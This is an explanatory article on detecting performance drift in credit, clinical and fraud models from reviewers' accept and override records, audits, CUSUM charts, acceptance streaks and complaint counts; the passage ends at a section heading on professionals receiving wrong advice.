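# Detecting model drift that human reviewers miss: early signals from accept and override records, and late signals from complaints

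## How a model can get worse without anyone noticing

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use statistical and machine-learning models to recommend decisions that a person then reviews. A credit model scores an applicant, and a loan officer approves or declines. An image model marks a possible bleed on a brain scan, and a radiologist signs the report. The reviewer accepts a recommendation by acting on the model's output as given, and overrides it by rejecting or changing it.

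Drift is any change after deployment that makes a model's outputs worse than they were at approval, whether the change is in the world, the input data or the surrounding software. Reviewers are supposed to catch bad outputs, but they miss some, and the organisation may then learn of the fault only through complaints, appeals or luck. In the summary of a report based on three workshops and a literature review, the US standards institute NIST (2026) listed "detecting performance degradation and drift" among the barriers to monitoring AI systems in use. Organisations already hold an inexpensive record that might help, showing which outputs their reviewers accepted or overrode and how quickly.

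### One decision, from input to diagnosis

Take an application for a credit card. Each stage in its life leaves something to measure, and the waits differ enormously.

| Stage | What the bank can measure | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing fields; changes in who applies | Same day, though a trend needs many applications |
| Model output | Spread of scores; share of recommended approvals; disagreement with a second model | Same day |
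| Human response | Accept or override; time spent on the case | Minutes to days |
| Outcome | Whether the customer repays | Up to 18–24 months; never for a declined applicant |
| Complaint | Number and content of complaints | Whenever a customer notices and bothers to write |
| Diagnosis | What went wrong, and since when | After someone investigates |

The last three stages can come in a different order. A declined applicant can complain the next morning, long before repayment data on approved applicants come in. Nobody will ever know for certain whether the decline was right, since a person without the card cannot miss a payment on it. Repayment data can therefore reveal wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, so lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of the bank examiners' manual from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, calls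 this practice "reject inferencing".

A bank can immediately compute three measures from reviewers' responses to a model's outputs. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. The accept-to-override ratio is the number of accepted outputs divided by the number overridden in the same period. A rapid accept streak is a series of consecutive acceptances by one reviewer, each made in less than a set time.

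Knowing whether the reviewers were right would be more useful, but it takes longer to find out. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, the false override rate is the share of correct outputs they override, and the missed error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted. Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to get that information early is to insert a planted case, which has a known wrong output, and see whether the reviewer catches it.

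Reviewers also have their own interests. US bank regulators warned in 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, that model users are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. For example, a loan officer with a sales target has much more reason to challenge a wrong refusal than a wrong approval. If the model drifts towards leniency, that officer's override rate may well fall.

Someone other than the reviewer usually diagnoses what is wrong with the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift across many cases and eventually retraining the model. It adds a compliance layer, where an officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. The radiologist's correction protects one patient, but it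 helps with diagnosis only if it reaches the designer with enough detail to show what was wrong.

### What changes when a model drifts

Write X for the inputs to a model and Y for the outcome it tries to predict. The textbook taxonomy starts from the two ways of factoring their joint probability:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The compact definitions in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) come from asking which factor moved and which stayed put.

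In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same: the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features turns out as it did before. For example, a bank may mail a card offer to people with a range of credit scores and get far more replies than it expected from those with weak scores. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the US national bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes this pattern. Total losses ran well above projection, although borrowers within each score range performed almost as predicted. By the definition above, this is hardly drift, since the scores were as good as before. A change in inputs does harm when the model learned little about the kind of cases that now arrive, such as when a lender applies a model built on borrowers with strong credit histories to people with poor ones.

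Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both a fever and a cough, and a clinic's model flags everyone with both. When 20% of visitors have flu, the model correctly flags 16 of every 100 visitors and wrongly flags 8, so two-thirds of its flags are right. When flu season ends and the share with flu drops to 5%, it correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags 9.5, so fewer than a third are right, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that measures such as accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) depend on the outcome's frequency, so a change in that frequency alone can set off alarms based on them.

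Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome, while P(X) stays the same. For example, a spam filter has learned that texts about a missed parcel delivery are mostly genuine. Fraudsters then start copying the couriers' wording, so the incoming messages look much the same as before, but many of them are now fraudulent.

A validation test that compares scores with outcomes can still miss concept drift if it measures only how well the model ranks applicants. In an example from the OCC, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and later meant 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the odds fall in the same proportion at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly and will pass the test.

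Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested how much drift a monitor can detect before outcomes arrive. He injected artificial drift into a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the true labels. A combination of signals that need no outcomes detected every case of covariate shift and of mixed drift. It missed concept drift whenever the inputs stayed the same, because no test that uses only the inputs can detect a change that does not affect them.

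A human reviewer can, at least in principle, know things that are not in the model's inputs. The OCC used the term "informational" for overrides based on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the same bank. If the world changes in a way the input fields do not record, a loan officer on the phone with the applicant might notice. This is the best theoretical reason to hope that override records contain information that input monitoring cannot supply.

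Faults in upstream data and software can also make a model worse. The FDIC manual has an example from credit scoring. Credit scores depend partly on how much of a card's limit the customer is using. When a bank failed to report the limit to the credit bureau, the scoring model might substitute the customer's highest past balance. Someone who owes $1,800 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and has never owed more than $2,000, then appears to be using 90% of the available credit instead of 18%, so their score drops even though nothing about them has changed.

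Many monitoring teams also call data quality failures drift, since they can set off the same alarms and do the same harm. Stricter usage excludes them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines feature drift as a change in P(X) and concept drift as a change in P(Y|X), and treats data quality as a separate subject with its own methods. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) notes that specialists have not settled on a vocabulary, and lists several names for each kind of shift. The broad sense suits the study of reviewers and complaints, because neither a loan officer nor a customer can tell a changed economy from a broken data feed. The strict distinction matters when a team diagnoses the problem and chooses a remedy, because retraining a model on corrupted inputs does not fix the fault.

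### The blind period

The blind period is the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Solozobov puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, where the bank waits for customers to report charges they did not make; months to years for insurance claims; and sometimes years for clinical predictions. For consumer credit, the OCC put it at up to 18 to 24 months after the loan.

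Even after the first outcomes arrive, reviewers must wait for enough of them to judge the model. The OCC warned that for some products, including certain small-business loans, a lender might need several quarters or even years to accumulate enough bad accounts to test the model properly. Building and validating a replacement could take another 12 to 24 months.

Organisations can shorten the wait for outcomes in several ways, each with a drawback. They can use an earlier outcome as a stand-in. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. They can also compare the model with a second model. The FDIC manual recommends this as an earlier check than waiting for results, with the caution that a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. Finally, they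 can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence scores, but Solozobov notes that these estimates are typically too high under concept drift.

A leading indicator can move before anyone has confirmed harm. A lagging indicator, such as complaints or appeals, moves only after harm has occurred and somebody has noticed it. These labels depend on which event the indicator is compared with. Overrides lag the fault in the model but can come well before the first complaint. If a bad software update goes live on a Monday, overrides can rise that afternoon, while complaints might follow in weeks and defaults a year later.

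Override records can supply both early and late signals. The OCC sorted banks' monitoring reports into "front-end" reports on the applicant population and its scores, which could serve as early warning, and "back-end" reports on how the loans performed. It put override reports in the back-end group, with the reports that can't be produced until accounts have aged. But overrides can be counted right away, and only judging whether they were good decisions requires that wait.

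### The reviewer who goes along

During the blind period, the reviewer may be the only person who looks at individual outputs. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, is the main reason a low override rate is ambiguous. The model may be doing well, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what those policies ask of them.

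The EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, this modest requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act's focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

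### Two meanings of "override", and how banks came to count them

"Override" covers two different acts. A doctor who clicks past a pop-up about a drug interaction dismisses a warning and continues with their own plan. A loan officer who approves an applicant below the cut-off score rejects a recommended decision and replaces it with another. The normal override rates for these two acts are very different. Warning systems can issue many alerts because dismissing a needless one takes one click, and a hospital may find that its staff dismiss most of them in an ordinary week. For credit scores, the trade site BankersOnline, in an undated answer to a reader, repeated a rumour that examiners grew suspicious above 10%, but said that no written procedure contained the figure. Although 10% is therefore not an established standard, a rate that would alarm a lender could be routine for a hospital's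 drug warnings, so comparing the two rates is not meaningful.

US banks were counting overrides long before machine learning became common in lending. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told them to set maximum override rates, record the reason for each override and track how the overridden loans performed. It defined the high-side override rate as the percentage of applicants scoring above the cut-off who were declined, and the low-side rate as the percentage of those scoring below it who were approved. Some banks individually reviewed applicants who scored near the cut-off, say 190 to 210, and left them out of the override count. The OCC objected because banks learn most about how well their score works from these marginal cases.

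Before 2011, supervisors worried chiefly that overrides would spoil a good model. The FDIC manual of 2007 compared having many overrides to having no cut-off score at all. The OCC had already recognized that frequent overrides might instead mean the model was missing something important, and this view became prominent in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the OCC and known as SR 11-7, came with a longer text in which the regulators made override analysis part of ongoing monitoring. In the version that the FDIC adopted in 2017, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The regulators offered no matching rule for a suspiciously low rate. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) was blunter about high rates, requiring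 banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff frequently and materially override.

The three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring bulletin. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps ongoing monitoring and mentions user feedback favourably, but does not use the word "override". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It does not cover generative or agentic AI.

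## What accept, override and complaint counts can show, and how soon

A low override rate is hard to interpret because the rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the model.

### Where overrides come from

Write e for the model's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong), d for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. The override rate r adds the wrong outputs that reviewers override to the correct ones that they override:

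$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

The missed error rate is e(1−d).

Suppose a lender's model is wrong on 5% of applications, and its loan officers override 60% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they override 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 38 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 68 overrides and 932 acceptances, an override rate of 6.8% and an accept-to-override ratio of 13.7. The officers accept the other 20 wrong outputs, which are 2% of the total.

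Even in this healthy state, most overrides (38 of 68) are mistakes, because the officers see 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. Most of the clinic's flu flags were wrong for the same reason once flu became rare.

Now let the lender's model get worse, or better.

| Situation | e | d | f | Override rate | Accept-to-override ratio | Missed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 60% | 4% | 6.8% | 13.7 | 2.0% |
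| Errors double, officers stay alert | 10% | 60% | 4% | 9.6% | 9.4 | 4.0% |
| Errors double, officers check less | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% | 19.8 | 7.0% |
| Errors double, only the catch rate falls | 10% | 32% | 4% | 6.8% | 13.7 | 6.8% |
| Model improves, officers stay alert | 1.4% | 60% | 4% | 4.8% | 19.8 | 0.6% |

If the officers stay alert, the override rate climbs. If they have come to trust the model and check less, the override rate falls even though the lender lets through three and a half times as many errors as before. In the fourth row, the lower catch rate exactly cancels the extra errors, so the override rate stays the same although missed errors have more than tripled. A manager who sees an override rate of 4.8% cannot tell the third row from the last, where the model has improved and missed errors are about a twelfth as common.

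The accept-to-override ratio adds no information beyond the override rate, r, since it equals (1−r)/r. It also exaggerates falls in the override rate, so a chart of the rate is easier to read. A rise of 2.8 points in the rate lowers the ratio by 4.3, while a fall of only 2.0 points raises it by 6.1.

Other totals can stay flat in the same way. In a synthetic fraud example in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the overall share of declined transactions rose only from 12.4% to 13.0% after drift began and never set off an alarm, because the drift had changed the kind of errors.

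This arithmetic weakens some proposals for using override records. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) would treat a high override rate in one category of cases as a sign of systematic misalignment between the model and the experts there, but those experts may simply be stricter. The paper's better idea is to record what the experts chose instead. If the model keeps recommending one option for a type of case and experts keep replacing it with the same alternative, the designer has something specific to investigate.

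### One observed number, three unknowns

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In their version, e is the true prevalence, d is the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and 1−f is its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that a single test on a single population gives one observed number but leaves three unknowns. Many combinations of e, d and f therefore fit any given override rate, and collecting more data of the same kind makes the rate more precise without showing which combination is correct.

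Anyone who knows d and f can solve for e. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

$$e = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

At baseline it gives (0.068 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 5%, the correct rate. But suppose the lender measured d and f a year ago, and the officers have since relaxed as in the third row. Putting the new override rate of 4.8% into the formula with the old values gives an error rate of 1.4%, about a seventh of the true 10%, which would falsely reassure the lender. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the sensitivity and specificity must carry over to the population under study. This is a strong assumption for reviewers, because their attention may change along with the model.

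The formula can expose some contradictions. If the override rate fell below 4%, the lender would get a negative error rate and would know that its figures for the officers were out of date. The formula gives no answer when d equals f, because officers who override right and wrong outputs equally often produce the same override rate whatever the model's error rate is.

The gap between d and f also determines how much the override rate changes when the model's error rate changes. At baseline, each one-point rise in the error rate adds 0.56 points to the override rate. Once the officers have relaxed, it adds only 0.28. So inattentive reviewers miss more of the current errors, and their override rate also rises less if the model gets worse.

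Automated checkers can also miss faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated a catch rate of roughly 20% for a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling customer transactions. If such a checker flags 10% of cases, the true fault rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it flags good work. The paper gives this range only as an illustration, because it measured the catch rate on patterns of faults rather than on single turns of a conversation. Its firmer conclusion is that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true fault rate. A reviewer's override rate near zero is just as uninformative, unless there is separate evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

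### Data that can separate the model from the reviewers

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted cases. In the example, 2.1% of accepted outputs are wrong at baseline and 7.4% are wrong after the officers relax. If the lender audits 100 accepted cases a week, it should expect about two errors in a normal week and seven after the change, a rise of about three and a half standard deviations. The audit would show this rise quickly, even though the override rate had fallen, which looked reassuring.

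Auditing only the overrides is not enough, because it can't show whether the officers have become less alert. The share of overrides that correct a real error rises from 44% at baseline to 62.5% when errors double, whether the officers stay alert or relax as in the third row. Auditing both overrides and acceptances gives all three unknowns. The wrong outputs among overrides give e·d, those among acceptances give e(1−d), and the two sum to e. The correct outputs among overrides then give f. During the blind period, however, an auditor can only give a more careful opinion, because the outcome is not yet known.

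Planted cases measure the catch rate directly. Out of 50, alert officers would catch about 30 and relaxed officers about 15, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The false override rate needs more test cases, because it is small and the formula is very sensitive to it. Testing the officers on 200 outputs known to be correct would estimate the 4% rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points. That uncertainty alone would give an estimated model error rate of 5% a standard error of about 2.4 points.

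Edwards and colleagues give an example of this problem from a survey in East Africa, where 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction for the test's error rates, the estimate dropped to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which a validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

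The lender could also have officers record their own decisions before they see the model's output. Suppose that on their own they would disagree with 65% of wrong outputs and 6% of correct ones. When the model's errors double, these initial disagreements rise from 9.0% of cases to 11.9%, even if final overrides fall from 6.8% to 4.8%. The lender could then see that officers were deferring to the model more often. It still would not know whether the officers or the model were right, and it would have to pay for a full human judgment on every case included.

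A second reviewer can provide some of the missing equations. Under the counting rule that Lewis and Torgerson explain, two tests applied to two populations with different disease rates give six independent counts. That is enough to estimate six unknowns, which are the disease rate in each population and two accuracy measures for each test. In principle, two loan officers could serve as the tests and two branches as the populations. But the calculation assumes that the officers make mistakes independently, which is probably untrue if both have seen the same recommendation. It also performs badly when the two populations have similar rates.

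Override records can somewhat reduce the number of audits needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a model's error rate from many cases with approximate labels, then corrects the estimate by the average mistake those labels make on a few audited cases with true labels. The estimate is unbiased even if the approximate labels are poor, as long as the audited cases are a random sample. The paper tests the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but a reviewer's final decision could also serve as the approximate label. With its baseline numbers and the best possible weighting, the lender could use override records to reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer audits. The saving drops to about 15% after the officers relax.

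### How long overrides and complaints take to stand out

Suppose the lender handles 1,400 applications a week. At baseline the officers override about 95 of them, with a standard deviation of √(1,400 × 0.068 × 0.932), or about 9.4. If errors double and the officers stay alert, the expected count rises to 134, about four standard deviations above the baseline, so one week of records is enough to notice the change.

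Complaints come from the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 2% of missed errors lead to a complaint, each six weeks after the decision. At baseline the lender misses 28 errors a week and receives an average of 0.56 complaints a week about them. After the error rate doubles, it misses 56 a week. From the seventh week onward it receives an average of 1.12 complaints a week, though in most weeks it still receives one or none.

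| | Overrides | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weekly count | 95.2 | 0.56 |
| Weekly count after errors double | 134.4 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation of the normal weekly count | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| Wait before the count can change | None | 6 weeks |
| Further time for a rise of two standard deviations | Just over one working day | About 7 weeks |
| Total | Just over one working day | About 13 weeks |

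The seven weeks come from a simple approximation. Let n be the number of decisions a week, c the chance that a missed error brings a complaint, and m₀ and m₁ the missed error rates before and after the change. The extra complaints reach two standard deviations after about k weeks:

$$k \approx \frac{4\,m_0}{n\,c\,(m_1 - m_0)^2}$$

Two standard deviations is a lenient test for counts this small. Over seven normal weeks, the lender would expect about four complaints and would get eight or more about 5% of the time. Over seven weeks after the change, it would expect about eight, so it would have only about an even chance of getting eight or more.

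These figures all depend on the assumed numbers. If 10% of missed errors brought a complaint, the seven weeks would shrink to about a week and a half, and at ten times the volume, to less than a week. Neither change would shorten the initial six weeks. A lender with only 140 decisions a week would need more than a year of complaints to detect the drift, but two or three weeks of override records.

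In reality customers do not all wait exactly six weeks. If a share g_j of complaints arrives j weeks after the decision, the expected number of complaints in week t is

$$C_t = n\,c \sum_j g_j\, m_{t-j}$$

where m_{t−j} is the missed error rate j weeks earlier. When delays are spread evenly between two and ten weeks, complaints begin to rise sooner but do not reach their new level until week ten, so the start of the fault is harder to date.

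If the officers instead relax, overrides fall from 95 to 67 a week, a drop of about three standard deviations, and a manager who watches only for increases will see nothing wrong. Missed errors climb to 98 a week, which eventually brings about two complaints a week. If the lender investigates whenever three or more complaints arrive in the same week, it will have about one false alarm a year and will notice this fault, on average, about three weeks after complaints begin to rise. Complaints therefore work best when the override count is misleading, though the lender still loses more than two months before it notices the fault.

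We found no published test of this comparison with real overrides and complaints, but *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) includes a related simulation. One detector tracked how a system's mix of actions departed from the expected mix, and the other counted prohibited actions. Each processed 400 decisions per step, with the false-alarm rate held to 5% or less on clean runs. The first detector gave a warning a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the second. The simulation guaranteed the first detector an early change to find, because the mix of permitted actions was set to change before prohibited actions rose. The claimed advantage is therefore limited to drift that develops in that order.

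Solozobov is less hopeful about overrides. He groups override frequencies with complaint rates, as operational signals that appear days or weeks after drift and cannot distinguish a worse model from a change in policy, season or staffing. His experiments did not test these signals, so the delay is his judgment. But he is right that the cause can be unclear, because a new manager who tells officers to be stricter can push the override rate to 9.6% with no change in the model.

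### CUSUM charts: adding up small changes

A doubling of errors is easy to see in the weekly override count, but most drift is probably smaller. If the error rate rises only from 5% to 6.2%, alert officers will make about nine more overrides a week. That is one standard deviation, so any single week will look ordinary. Gaube and colleagues include clusters of overrides among the signals that safety teams should watch, and ask those teams to distinguish random variation from systematic drift, for which the teams need a rule.

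Checking each week separately against a low threshold is a poor rule because every check is another chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates 50 weeks of an AI assistant whose true rate of fabricated answers stays at 28%, below an alarm threshold of 30%. Fresh statistical tests each week raised four false alarms, while a monitor designed for repeated checking raised none.

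In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly tests raised their first alarm in week 10, before the rate had changed, and the careful monitor didn't raise one until week 38. It was slow partly because it tracks the average over all weeks since launch, so a long run of good weeks makes a recent fault harder to detect.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up weekly deviations from a baseline but never lets the total fall below zero, so good weeks don't offset later bad ones. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes its later use for detecting concept drift. The user sets the baseline, an allowance that the chart subtracts each week, and a threshold that triggers an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a quality-control textbook, sets the allowance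 at half the shift the user wants to detect.

For the lender, the baseline is 95.2 overrides a week. Half a standard deviation is 4.7, so the chart subtracts about 100 from each week's count. It adds the result to the running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes five standard deviations, or 47. Here it is with invented counts, where the model gets worse in week 4:

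| Week | Overrides | Minus 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 101 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 108 | +8 | 8 |
| 5 | 103 | +3 | 11 |
| 6 | 111 | +11 | 22 |
| 7 | 99 | −1 | 21 |
| 8 | 109 | +9 | 30 |
| 9 | 104 | +4 | 34 |
| 10 | 112 | +12 | 46 |
| 11 | 103 | +3 | 49 (alarm) |

No week comes near 123, which is three standard deviations above normal, so a conventional chart that tests each week separately would not have raised an alarm. The point where the total last rose above zero also gives a rough start date for the fault, here week 4.

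According to the textbook's figures, a CUSUM with these settings takes 10.4 periods on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a conventional chart with limits at three standard deviations takes 43.9. The CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 465 periods, and the conventional chart does so slightly more often. The conventional chart is faster at detecting a sudden shift of four standard deviations, taking 1.2 periods on average against 2.0, so quality engineers often run both.

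A second running total should track falls in weekly overrides. Each week, it adds the amount by which overrides fall short of about 90.5. If overrides drop to 67 a week because the officers have become less vigilant, the total grows by roughly 23 a week and passes the alarm threshold of 47 in the third week. The alarm could equally mean that the model has improved, and only an audit of accepted cases can show which explanation is right.

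Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with a shift injected at a known time in 48 runs. At a threshold of four standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the shifts, with an average delay of 1.5 monitoring windows and 59 false alarms. At eight, it detected 38, with an average delay of 2.9 windows and 11 false alarms. These averages exclude the shifts that the chart missed, so they understate the delay at both settings. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* found that raising the alarm setting on its fraud monitor from 3 to 4 lengthened the average delay from 18 batches to 35, and that a setting of 5 missed one drift in five. It chose 3 on the grounds that a few extra false alarms cost a lender less than an undetected breach of fair-lending law.

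A fair comparison between overrides and complaints should give both charts the same false-alarm rate. At one false alarm in about 465 weeks, the override chart detects the doubling of errors in about two weeks if officers stay alert. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM chart for complaints would take about 22 weeks, including the six-week wait. Allowing the complaint chart one false alarm a year would cut the total to about 13 or 14 weeks.

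### Splitting the record by reviewer

The separate charts that managers often want for each reviewer detect drift much more slowly than one chart for the whole office. If the lender's 1,400 weekly decisions are shared equally among 20 officers, each handles 70 and normally overrides about five. When the model's errors double and the officers stay alert, the expected number of overrides per officer rises to nearly seven. That increase is 0.9 standard deviations for one officer, compared with 4.2 for the whole office, so it takes 20 times as long to collect equally strong evidence from one officer's record. Twenty separate CUSUM charts would also produce a false alarm about every 23 weeks between them, even if each chart averaged only one every 465 weeks.

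Splitting the counts does help when the fault is concentrated. Suppose one loan product accounts for 140 of the weekly decisions, and a broken data feed raises the model's error rate on that product from 5% to 30%. Alert officers would then override about 20 more of its cases each week. That increase is 6.6 standard deviations of the product's weekly override count, but only 2.1 of the whole office's. Splitting by product, data source or software version is therefore more useful for finding model faults, which are likely to be concentrated in one of these groups, while splitting by officer is more useful for studying the officers.

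### Streaks of acceptances

A long unbroken run of acceptances looks like an officer who has stopped reading, and a supervisor may want to investigate it. But long runs are common in random sequences. Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, derives the usual length of the longest one. A run of acceptances can begin only after an override, apart from the first decision. With a 93.2% accept rate, 1,000 decisions contain about 68 overrides, and the chance that the next R decisions are all acceptances is 0.932 to the power R. The expected number of runs of at least R is therefore 68 × 0.932^R. Setting this to one gives a typical longest run:

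$$R = \frac{\ln\!\big(n(1-p)\big)}{\ln(1/p)} = \frac{\ln 68}{\ln(1/0.932)} \approx 60$$

where n is the number of decisions and p the accept rate. The formula for the average in Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, comes out slightly higher, at about 68, with a standard deviation of 18. Schilling's 95% range runs from about 41 to 112. An officer who is doing nothing unusual could therefore accept 100 outputs in a row.

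These formulas are approximations. *longest runs in coin tossing comparison* found them poor for 250 trials or fewer and practically exact for 3,000 or more. The 1,000 trials here fall between those sizes, but the range is so wide that a small error would not change the conclusion.

The longest streak is also less sensitive to change than the number of overrides. If the override rate falls from 6.8% to 4.8%, the average longest streak in 1,000 decisions rises from about 68 to 90, or little more than one standard deviation. The number of overrides falls from 68 to 48, or about two and a half standard deviations. A supervisor who looks for the longest streak among 20 officers, each with 1,000 decisions, should expect to find one of about 100 even if every officer works normally.

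With a time limit, a slow acceptance also breaks the streak. Suppose an officer normally accepts half of all outputs in under ten seconds, and either overrides the rest or accepts them more slowly. The longest streak of rapid acceptances in 1,000 decisions is typically about nine, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 14. If the officer speeds up until 80% of decisions are rapid acceptances, the longest streak typically grows to about 24, well above that range. Speed adds information that the override count lacks, because an officer can get faster without changing any decisions.

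All of this assumes that each decision is independent of the one before, which is often untrue in work queues. Suppose the officer's 1,000 cases include ten batches of 40 simple renewals, and the officer rapidly accepts 95% of those and 20% of everything else. The overall share of rapid acceptances is still half. But each batch has a 13% chance of producing 40 rapid acceptances in a row, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the ten does. If the decisions were independent, the chance of such a streak would be less than one in a billion. A supervisor using the simple formula would wrongly accuse an officer whose streak came from a batch of simple renewals.

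Gordon and colleagues note that their approach extends to sequences in which each result depends on the one before. A simpler safeguard is to compare the streak with those of other officers who worked through a similar queue in the same order. Even then, an unusual streak shows only that the officer worked fast. Planted cases can test whether the officer would have caught an error.

### Why a complaint total hides its causes

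The number of complaints a fault produces depends on how many errors get through and how readily customers complain. If the lender's missed errors double but a clumsy new complaints form halves the share of customers who write in, the expected number stays at 0.56 a week. Conversely, a newspaper article about unfair lending can double complaints with no change in the model.

A total can also combine several faults. Customers notice some faults later than others, so complaints may not arrive in the order the faults began. Suppose a larger lender receives three complaints a week about other matters. In week 1, an error in the data feed makes its model charge self-employed customers too much interest, which they notice about ten weeks later. In week 7, a software update makes the model refuse people who have recently moved house, and they complain after two weeks. Each fault eventually brings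 three complaints a week.

| Week | Other complaints | Overcharged self-employed customers (fault began in week 1) | Refused recent movers (fault began in week 7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9–10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 11–13 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 14 onward | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The lender's staff see only the last column. When the total doubles in week 9, they look for a recent change, find the software update, and reverse it at the start of week 12. Complaints about refusals stop two weeks later, and the total drops from nine to six. The repair appears to have worked, and staff could attribute the remaining complaints, still double their old level, to a backlog. But the older fault is still overcharging people, as it has since week 1.

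Sorting the same complaints by the date of the disputed decision, rather than the date of the letter, separates the two faults. The overcharged customers' loans go back to week 1, while the wrongful refusals begin in week 7. This method works only if someone records the decision date and the customer's circumstances with every complaint, and if there are enough complaints to sort. At the earlier example's rate of 1.12 complaints a week, filling even a small table would take months.

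## Experiments on whether people notice wrong or worsening outputs

The lender's calculation used assumed catch rates of 60% for officers when they are alert and 30% when they relax. Experiments can measure these rates because the researchers choose which outputs to make wrong and count how many people override them.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Human-factors psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and missed some faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group caught far fewer of the faults the system missed than those in the alternating group. The researchers called this lapse complacency.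 In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught most of the missed faults whether or not reliability was constant.

Reviewers may miss drift because they have least reason to keep checking a model that has behaved steadily for a year, and because most of them have other work to do. A poor aid can also be worse than none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which people did worse with an aid than without it, and research by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold for this at 70–75% reliability.

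### Professionals who receive wrong advice

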